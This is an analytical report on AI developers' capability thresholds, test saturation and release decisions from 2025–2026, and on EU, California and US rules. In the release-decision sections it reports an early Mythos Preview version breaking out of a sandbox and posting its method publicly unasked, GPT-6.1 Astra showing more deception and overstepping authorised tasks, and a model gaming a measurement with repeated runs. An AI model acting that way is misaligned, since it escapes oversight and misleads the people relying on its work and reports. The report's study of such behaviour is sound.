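These grades cover only published commitments, so a company gets no credit for careful procedures it hasn't published and no penalty for ignoring detailed promises. The scoring also involved judgement. Stelling and colleagues write that no company sets a measurable threshold for its safeguards, but xAI had a limit on how often its model could answer dangerous questions, which looks very much like one. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

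In the December 2025 version of its comparison, which covers the same twelve companies, METR found capability thresholds in nine. In the passages METR quotes, eight of the nine companies describe their thresholds in words and only xAI uses test scores, though METR adds that Magic also relies heavily on benchmarks. Neither survey counts the individual thresholds of each kind. Several of the verbal thresholds contain quantities:

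| Company | Example of a threshold or limit |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely |
| Google DeepMind | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Microsoft | The model can complete a range of general tasks that would take a person several days |
| OpenAI | The model cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months |
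| Magic | The model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure |
| xAI | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries |

OpenAI's and Magic's figures are more precise than "substantially faster", but they describe effects in the world that no benchmark measures directly. Outsiders would struggle to check them, because OpenAI holds the evidence on its own pace of research.

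Companies have also removed numbers from their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that an older version of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantially faster AI progress, while the newer version refers only to historical rates. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, which the company dropped from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds.

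Both surveys describe 2025 versions, and several companies have since revised their frameworks. Version 3 of Anthropic's framework, published in February 2026, no longer commits the company to pausing unilaterally. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) emphasises flexibility, and the company expects to revise it significantly. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* adds "Tracked Capability Levels" to its existing critical capability levels. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from the one METR compared, has risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

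### Frameworks and templates that name a test

xAI's numerical limits lasted less than a year. The December 2025 version of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) had two conditions for release. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry test. It also had to be dishonest in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

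Both limits concern how a model behaves, not what it can do. A model could know more virology than any expert and still meet the first limit by refusing to answer. Such a limit does not become obsolete as models get more capable, but it also cannot show that their capabilities have increased. The 2025 framework also listed four capability tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test and Cybench, but set no limit for any of them. Leading models have since saturated Cybench.

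The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* called the numerical limits "near-meaningless", even when xAI met them. Because xAI had published those limits, the post could also criticise how xAI applied them to its coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. xAI did not disclose whether the model met the limit on restricted queries. It also played down the MASK result on the grounds that people would use the model mainly for coding, although the framework made no exception for coding models.

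xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, contains neither limit in its section on accepting risk. That section refers to risk tiers and safety margins, and leaves the final decision to "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The passages on measuring risk no longer name the tests, so outsiders can check much less.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies whose models are well behind the best. It names the tests and gives reference scores, but leaves the limits blank for each company to fill in. On a laboratory-protocol test, for example, the reference scores are 79% for human experts, 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 57.4% for GPT-4o. The company should set its limit significantly below these scores. If a model reaches the limit on any listed test, the company has to begin full dangerous-capability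 evaluations and prepare stronger protections.

Saturation matters less for these low limits than it would for a threshold meant to mark real danger. The limits separate models that are clearly too weak to worry about from those that need proper testing, and an old test can still do that until all of a company's models exceed the limit. The company can then change the tests or the scores. A committee must approve the change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the company must publish it with links to the earlier versions.

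For more capable models, the template describes the dangerous abilities in words and adds two kinds of published score. If a model scores below the "early warning threshold", the company is confident that it has not reached the dangerous level. A "hazardous capability indicator" is the company's best estimate of how a model at that level would score. A result between the two leaves open whether the model has reached that level, much as a score above 60% does in the troubleshooting example.

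In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have published a framework that uses yellow lines for early warnings and red lines for intolerable risks. The laboratory applied it to current models across seven areas of risk in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Liu, Yu and colleagues updated that assessment in February 2026. Under the framework, whether a model has crossed a line depends on the setting in which people use it and the source of the threat, as well as the model's abilities. A benchmark score measures only the model's abilities, so it could not by itself establish that a model had crossed a line.

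### Words or numbers

The main argument for verbal thresholds is that they remain usable after the tests become outdated. "Significant help for a novice making a biological weapon" means the same after a benchmark saturates, and it describes the concern directly rather than through a proxy. Microsoft's 2025 framework used qualitative thresholds because of their "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while the science is still young. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found no clear link between Anthropic's risk indicators and particular tests or scores. It notes that Anthropic prefers an affirmative case (a reasoned argument that a model is safe) to a fixed set of board-approved evaluations because the affirmative case is more flexible.

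A limit set as a test score can also seem more precise than it is. The model o3 scored 59% on one version of the Virology Capabilities Test and 44% on the other. If a framework in early 2025 had set a limit of 50% on this test, o3 would have been over or under it depending on the version used, which few people would have thought to specify.

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used terms such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying what counts as meaningful. When a threshold depends on a word like "meaningful" or "significant", the developer usually decides what the word means, after it has seen the results. Outsiders cannot show that it decided wrongly. Nor can anyone calculate how often a test would wrongly pass a dangerous model, because that calculation needs a definite pass mark.

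Some companies already combine a threshold stated in words with a numerical rule for each trial. Amazon's framework sets a threshold of "material uplift" without a figure. Gupta and colleagues used a 10% rule to apply that threshold in their trial, and Amazon can replace the rule for the next trial without rewriting the framework. The rule is useful to outsiders mainly if they can see that the testers chose it before they had the results.

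Reed and colleagues recommend something similar for model reports. A developer would register in advance an indicative set of results that would suggest substantially higher risk than expected. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together, so the developer could still depart from this set if new information came to light. This is weaker than a binding threshold, but the developer would have to change its mind in public.

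How much the public learns from such a change depends on the developer's explanation. Google DeepMind and xAI weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025 without giving clear reasons, according to Stelling and colleagues, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something or lowered their standards. Anthropic published extensive reasoning when it dropped its pause commitment, so people can assess that reasoning even if they disagree with it.

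### Statements about withheld details

Even a precise threshold is hard to check if the test is secret, as xAI's set of restricted queries was. McCaslin and colleagues propose that when details are too sensitive to publish, the developer share them with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which would write a statement for the model report. If the withheld details concern elicitation, for example, the statement could confirm that the testers followed good practice.

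When Reed and colleagues graded the three reports, they were willing to count withheld details as reported if a statement of this kind covered them. Even so, no report met the elicitation criterion.

A statement from an outside body is much more informative if that body reran the test than if it only received a document. Stelling and colleagues found few commitments to outside checks in the twelve frameworks. No company scored above 25% for letting outsiders vet or help to design its evaluation methods. Anthropic scored highest for letting them repeat the tests, with 50%. All twelve scored 0% for promising to let outside evaluators write and publish their findings without interference, so a reader who finds a favourable statement in a model report has no assurance that the company would have printed an unfavourable one.

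## Release decisions in which test results were used

Several release decisions from 2025 and 2026 show how developers applied their safety frameworks. The useful questions about each decision are what the threshold required, what the tests and other evidence showed, and whether a different score would have changed the outcome.

### Claude Opus 4 and the biological threshold

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it had not used before. The threshold for these protections was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use CBRN weapons. Anthropic explained that its policy required the stronger protections if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it.

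Anthropic divided its tests into two kinds. A *rule-out* test can show that a model is too weak to have reached the threshold, while a *rule-in* test can show that it has reached it. The Anthropic model report for Claude Opus 4 and its smaller sibling, Claude Sonnet 4, gives a mark for each of these biology tests:

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
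| Second long virology task | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above | Above |
| Private questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Four sets of laboratory-skill questions | Human level on all four | Three of four | Not reached |
| Evading DNA suppliers' safety screening | A complete design that passes several screens | Not reached | Not reached |

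Opus 4 scored above the threshold on two tests, below it on three, and in the undecided range on the second virology task. The policy had no formula for combining these results. The tests also differed in quality. Even Anthropic's previous model had beaten the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Anthropic considered the scoring of the weapons questions unreliable because it was done by hand.

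Sonnet 4 fell on the same side of the mark as Opus 4 on every test except the first virology task, and both models stayed below the 2.8 limit in the uplift trial. Yet Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold and that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached it. Expert opinion contributed to these different conclusions. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte, who questioned the models over three days, thought that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. They saw some improvement in Sonnet 4, but not enough to increase harm.

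Anthropic had also made most of the decision before it had the scores. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet that its next most advanced model would get stronger protections, even if nobody had yet shown that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready in time and to learn from running them. Anthropic might therefore have released Opus 4 under the same protections even if its scores had been lower. The scores probably mattered more for Sonnet 4, which kept the ordinary protections.

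The new protections included *classifiers*, separate AI models that check users' requests and the main model's replies and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways round them. To make the model harder to steal, it limited how fast data could leave its systems, since a model's files are very large. It was still assessing whether Opus 4 needed all these protections, and said it might return to the lower level if not. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined whether the tests supported the decision. The tests supported the claim that Anthropic could not rule the capability out, but not a claim that Opus 4 had it.

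### OpenAI's "High" classification

Two months later, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, a tool that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. It was the first OpenAI product classified this way, according to Fortune (2025). A model reaches the threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this but was taking a precautionary approach, and it switched on the safeguards that its framework sets for the High level. The GPT-5 model report gives the same explanation, in almost the same words, for the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers.

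Test scores did not settle the classification here either, but the two companies described their uncertainty differently. Anthropic had a published rule for models it could not clear, and on a plain reading that rule required the stronger protections for Opus 4, whereas OpenAI presented its step as a choice.

Once a developer classifies a model as High, it treats the model as dangerous, and the argument for release depends on the model's safeguards rather than its limited capabilities. The developer then most needs to measure how well the safeguards work, because a new way around the classifiers could matter much more than a few extra points on a virology test.

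### Claude Mythos Preview and its restricted release

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access only to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive cybersecurity. This was the most restrictive of the decisions on dangerous capabilities described here, and it was not based on a threshold. Anthropic states in a footnote to the model report that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's safety framework.

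Mythos Preview did much better than Claude Opus 4.6 on the tests. It scored 83% on CyberGym, in which a model has to reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real open-source software, while Opus 4.6 scored 67%. In another test, the model had to turn crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks on part of the browser, with some of its defences removed. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred earlier attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably, and could use four different flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

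None of these tests had a published score that would have triggered a restriction. Anthropic considered its older hacking puzzles nearly all saturated and had turned to real software. It based the decision on its finding that the model could, without help, discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. That finding is direct evidence of a dangerous ability, but it would have been hard to express beforehand as a percentage. Tests of this kind are also hard to standardise, because the supply of undiscovered flaws changes as people find and fix them.

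Restricting access made sense partly because the same ability is useful for defence. For this reason, Anthropic monitored its partners' use of the model without automatically blocking requests, but planned to block the most dangerous uses in models for general release. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it later developed its Claude Fable models to make abilities at the level of Mythos Preview more widely available. Access to a dangerous capability therefore depended on the available safeguards as well as on the capability itself.

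The tests were less useful for an earlier decision about internal use. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. An early version of Mythos Preview passed and went into internal use on 24 February. Early versions then took some reckless actions. In one test, a version told to break out of a closed-off computer did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not been aware of this level of risk when it first deployed these versions. Its automated checks had poorly simulated the long working sessions on networked computers in which such behaviour occurred.

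### How Anthropic's policy changed the role of scores

Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic reported on under version 3 of its policy, adopted in February 2026. Earlier versions required the company to determine whether each model needed a particular safety level, so its model reports concentrated on whether a test could show that a model had or had not crossed a threshold. Version 3 still requires Anthropic to address whether it has crossed its thresholds, but puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk, which the company publishes in regular risk reports. When it releases a significantly more capable model between these reports, it has to explain how the model changes the assessment.

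In 2025, a score above 80% on a long virology task was taken to show that a model had the dangerous capability. In 2026, Anthropic called a score above 80% on the same kind of task a "benchmark of notable capability". Mythos Preview scored 81% and 94% on two such tasks, and 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the experts' average. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower biological threshold, and applied strong safeguards without settling the question.

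According to the new model report, exactly where the threshold sits matters less for the overall risk once protections are in place. A developer with good safeguards can therefore reasonably spend its time testing them instead of refining a biology score. But outsiders can no longer work out what the company should do by comparing a score with a threshold. They have to judge a long, partly secret argument about capabilities, safeguards and likely attackers.

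Other developers, such as xAI and Microsoft, also gave themselves more room for judgement in 2026. This does not always mean a lower standard, since OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

### AI research after the tests saturated

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic is worried that AI systems could speed up the development of their successors in a feedback loop, and it wants the threshold to apply early in that process.

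Anthropic had previously used a set of automated research tasks to rule out that a model was greatly speeding up research, reasoning that a model that failed the tasks could not be doing so. Mythos Preview passed nearly all of them. On one task it made a program run 399 times faster; a 300-fold improvement corresponded to about 40 hours of skilled human work. The report gives the results only for comparison with older models, and states that Anthropic did not use them for its decision.

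Anthropic turned to less direct evidence, including an index that combines results from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale, so it can include models that were run on only some of the benchmarks. Anthropic then fitted a line to its best models' scores over time and checked whether the line had become steeper. The recent slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the company split the two periods.

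Most of that range is above the factor of two in the threshold, but Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed it. It gave four reasons:

- Interviews with the staff involved attributed the identifiable gains to human research, done without much help from the AI models of the time.
- The index looks backwards. It reflects the work that went into Mythos Preview, while the threshold concerns what Mythos Preview will contribute to later models.
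- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power for experiments. Anthropic calculated that progress as a whole had less than doubled, and that doubling it this way would take a productivity gain about ten times as large.
- Some early reports that the model had made major discoveries by itself turned out to be exaggerated. In some cases, it had carried out an approach that a person had specified.

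The first reason is the most direct, but Anthropic admitted that it was also the hardest to support in public because details of the research were sensitive. The second is a general problem with using trends for a threshold, because the evidence arrives after the event.

Anthropic also surveyed 18 members of staff. One thought that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on its scaffolding. The company suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not do so this time. Evaluators should be wary of such follow-up, because if a company questions only the answers that suggest danger, the survey's estimate of the model's capability can fall but not rise.

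The most important factor was staff's everyday experience with Mythos Preview. They used it extensively, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The official responsible for the policy made this judgement by talking to employees and observing their work. As examples, the report describes mistakes such as a tutorial with repeated factual errors, and about 160 extra runs of a program in which the model mostly repeated identical code to get a favourable measurement by chance. These examples are useful, but nobody could turn them into a score. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

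METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion on AI research. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see.

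### Three assessments from autumn 2026

By the summer, the estimates were very close to the threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR reviewed the relevant section with access to the full text, and calculated that Anthropic's unpublished figures implied a factor of 1.97. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July. But most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

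A difference of 0.03 is far too small for measurements of this kind to detect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was a larger study. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

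Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) shows how much METR's estimate depends on the method. Other reasonable analyses gave factors between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Overall, METR judged the factor to be about two on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

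METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. This is consistent with Anthropic's explanation in April that human research produced the gains in Mythos Preview. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

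On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its forecasts for future models and the speed of its work as a whole, not on measurements of existing models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies if the company comes to "observe or expect" a doubling. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the model report for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are consistent, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

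Google DeepMind had reached a different conclusion about its own work in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), it found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. The three assessments did not measure the same thing:

| | Google DeepMind on itself, October | METR on Anthropic, 5 November | Anthropic on itself, 10 November |
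|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Has our progress sped up? | Has Anthropic's progress sped up since October 2025? | Do we observe or expect a doubling? |
| Main evidence | An internal capability index, and how often code changes needed a person | Anthropic's index, other internal data and interviews | Forecasts for future models and the overall rate of progress |
| Finding | Steady progress; people steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes | About twice the earlier rate | Threshold met |
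| Role of AI | No significant speed-up; credited one above-trend model to more computing power and organisational investment | Perhaps 80% of the current acceleration | No published estimate in the filing |

METR and Google DeepMind could both be right, because they studied different companies. Their indices also contain different tests, so a factor of two on each may not be equivalent. Google DeepMind's result shows why the share of code that AI writes is a poor indicator for this threshold. Faster coding speeds up research only to the extent that coding was the bottleneck. The company's position may also be changing. The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. An interview is weaker evidence than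 a measured index, but this one is more recent.

Anthropic's announcement is harder to check than the other two. METR could at least examine the acceleration that had already appeared in the company's data, although Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The redactions covered forecasts for future models, which are the basis of the new determination. In the filing, Anthropic does not specify which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

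Meeting the threshold did not stop development. Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Its policy's plans for this situation include recording all critical development activity, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and testing its models' behaviour more systematically. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Mowshowitz (2026) drew a much more urgent conclusion from METR's figures in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He argued that, on a simple extrapolation, AI that fully improves itself could be less than a year away, though he accepted that the estimates might be wrong.

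### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped a release in September 2026 because of test results, but the tests concerned the model's tendencies rather than its dangerous capabilities. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

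This case may show why alignment results are more likely than capability thresholds to block a release, but it should not count as evidence that capability thresholds can do so. A company that finds a dangerous ability can often restrict access or add classifiers, then release the model. If the model deceives its users or exceeds its instructions, every ordinary customer is exposed to the fault, and filters for dangerous topics would not remove it. Training a better version may be the simplest remedy. The reports give no pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed a fixed test or managers weighed several results and decided not to release it.

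### Scores as part of a judgement

Test scores did not automatically trigger the decision in any of the capability cases. Anthropic planned the protections for Opus 4 before it had the results, OpenAI acted without definitive evidence, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for reasons outside its policy. In April 2026 Anthropic set aside an index reading that was mostly above two, and in November it declared that the threshold had been met, based on forecasts.

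Scores still influenced release decisions. Anthropic looked harder at Opus 4 because it scored clearly better than the previous model, and had to admit that it could no longer rule out much with the research tasks because they were saturated. High scores tended to lead to more investigation, after which people judged the evidence as a whole. Koessler and colleagues had intended roughly this role for risk estimates, not for capability tests.

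Saturation has made judgement more important. When a test became too easy, Anthropic dropped it from the report or kept it only for comparison, and relied instead on trends, staff surveys, expert opinion and work on real software. These replacements can be closer to the real concern than a benchmark is, but they are harder for another team to repeat. Most of the benchmarks in the trend index were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's position on the scale uncertain. Anthropic acknowledged in April that its assessments increasingly relied on subjective judgements.

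A better test would help less if models saturated it as quickly as they did AISI's Zero Energy range. A developer that replaces its tests this often cannot keep the same numerical limit for long, even if it chose the first one carefully.

### Precaution and the problem of proving it wrong

Anthropic observed in 2025 that as models approach a threshold, it takes longer to determine whether they have reached it. This is one argument for precaution, because a company that waits for proof before adding protections could release a dangerous model while it is still running the tests. Another is that adding protections early gives the company time to find their weaknesses. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence, and presented this as an example for other developers.

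The limited burden of the protections supports the same conclusion. Anthropic expected its classifiers to add only a moderate amount of computing and to affect a narrow range of requests. Under Kaur's cost rule, a company needs very strong evidence of safety to justify leaving out protections that would be only a small burden if they proved unnecessary. The argument is weaker when precaution would mean withholding a useful model altogether or stopping research.

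The objection to a precautionary decision is that it can make the threshold unfalsifiable. If a company acts "as if" a model had crossed the threshold, without judging whether it has, no later result can show that the company was wrong about the model. In May 2025, Anthropic promised to keep assessing whether Opus 4 needed the stronger protections. Almost a year later, with a far more capable model, it still found it hard to be confident about the lower biological threshold. Reed and colleagues noted that the report on Opus 4 had not described what evidence would change its conclusion.

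Loosely worded thresholds make this worse. Anthropic's higher biological threshold applies to models that significantly help expert teams trying to make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes. In April 2026 the company conceded that on a "very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already did this, simply by making such teams more productive. It said it had meant something closer to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably revise the text. This is a reasonable interpretation, and Anthropic published its reasoning, but it did so in the report on a model that would have crossed the threshold as written.

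The same report also contains a rule that is easier to check. More than a dozen experts rated how much the model helped, from 0 to 4. Anthropic would have treated the ratings as a meaningful sign of the higher capability if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, had given a 4. None did, and the median rating was 2, which met Anthropic's threshold for the lower capability. The ratings are subjective and the group was small, so another panel might have given higher ratings, but readers can see which result would have counted against the conclusion.

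A developer can take precautions and still make a claim that others can test. It could add safeguards immediately and publish which results would lead it to remove them. For a threshold based on expectation, it could publish a forecast with a date, or give the forecast to an outside evaluator if it is sensitive. Anthropic has good reason to use expectations, because waiting for a measured doubling could delay action until the feedback loop was well under way. But unless someone outside the company can later compare the forecast with the outcome, nobody will learn whether the determination was too early, too late or about right.

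## Government rules, shared standards and proposed common scales

The EU and California both have binding rules for companies that develop the most capable models. Each law uses an exact number to define which models it covers, but neither sets a test score at which a model counts as dangerous. Developers choose their own thresholds, although both laws restrict how they can use those thresholds.

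### The EU's risk tiers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The model's provider must then evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and keep it secure, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now demand information or access to a model, or have a model recalled.

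The Act requires developers to evaluate models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Few such protocols exist for dangerous capabilities, so companies need another way to show that they comply, such as the EU's Code of Practice. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter describe the Code as a voluntary tool. Companies that sign it face less paperwork, but according to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), signing creates no legal presumption that they comply with the Act.

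The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires every signatory to assess four risks from general-purpose AI (GPAI): CBRN weapons, cyber-offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule the risk out. Their evaluations must be valid and reproducible, which includes using large enough samples and measuring statistical power. Testers must match the elicitation that relevant attackers could manage and reduce the chance that a model sandbags.

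For each of these risks, the signatory defines *systemic risk tiers*, which work much like capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached. A signatory whose models have passed every tier therefore has to write a new one. The signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. If the estimate were published, outsiders could later check it.

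Signatories may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable after allowing for a safety margin. The margin has to cover weak elicitation, improvements after the assessment and safeguards that fail. It covers more than the margin Jiang and Yang calculated for machined parts, which allows only for sampling error. But the Code does not specify how large the margin should be or require any particular test for its "measurable" tiers. Two signatories could therefore place equally capable models in different tiers and both follow the Code.

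The Code requires signatories to send the Commission's AI Office a detailed model report, including sample inputs and outputs from the evaluations, and in most cases to bring in independent evaluators. Officials can therefore compare tiers across companies' reports. The public gets at most a summary, and the published documents usually don't contain enough detail to make that comparison.

### California's SB 53

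California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and how they assess whether a model has reached them. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

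The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Koessler and colleagues use "risk threshold" to mean a severity of harm combined with a probability. The law's definition gives a severity but no probability, so a developer cannot calculate whether its model is over the limit.

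SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable by requiring it to follow the framework it publishes. This gives companies a legal reason to keep their frameworks vague, because it is much easier to show that a company broke a commitment to a numerical pass mark than a commitment to "an overall judgment". xAI's revised framework, which left out its earlier numerical limits, took effect six months after the law did. The timing is weak evidence that the law was the reason, because companies had already been removing numbers from their frameworks before 2026.

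Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years. A regulator could therefore check later whether a redacted threshold was reasonable.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), argues that how California applies the law matters beyond the state. Congress could replace the law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

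### Guidance on how to test

NIST's guidance is voluntary and sets no pass marks. It deals with how to run a test and interpret the result, in three documents:

- The guidance on misuse risk, which NIST issued as a second draft in January 2025, asks developers to decide in advance how much risk they will accept. They should then measure the risk and manage it before release.
- The guidance on automated benchmarks covers choosing a test that fits the question, running it, and reporting the result with enough detail for others to interpret it.
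- The guidance on statistical models explains how to estimate a model's ability and the difficulty of each question together, and how to decide whether a score describes a fixed set of questions or a wider population.

The UK's AI Security Institute announced in October 2026 that it plans to develop technical best practice. Like NIST, it can't require companies to follow its advice. But it runs dangerous-capability evaluations itself, so it knows from experience which details change a score.

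Advice on method stays useful for longer than a standard test. AISI's Zero Energy range was soon too easy for the best models, but the recommendation to state the scaffold, the token limit and the number of attempts would have applied to that test and will apply to its replacement. Good methods alone don't make results comparable, though, because two teams can follow the same advice with different tests and report well-documented scores on different scales.

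The table below compares these rules with the US executive order discussed next.

| Document | Is it binding? | Numbers it contains | What the numbers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | 10^25 training operations | Which models the law presumes to pose systemic risk |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | No, but it is one way to show compliance with the Act | No pass mark for any test | – |
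| California's SB 53 | Yes | 10^26 operations; $500 million in revenue; 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Who is covered and what counts as a catastrophe |
| NIST guidance | No | No pass mark for any test | – |
| Executive Order 14409 | On federal agencies; companies choose whether to give early access | A classified threshold; up to 30 days of early access | Which models are "covered", and how long the government has to examine them |

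### Executive Order 14409 and the classified benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register (2026) published it three days later. Section 3 gave the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

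The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final determination, and NIST is only consulted. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST.

The second part of the system is a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to covered models. According to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026), developers are invited to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before wider release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also describes this as access before release. The 30-day deadlines it lists, which expired on 2 July, are separate from the review period and apply to tasks such as setting up a clearinghouse for software flaws.

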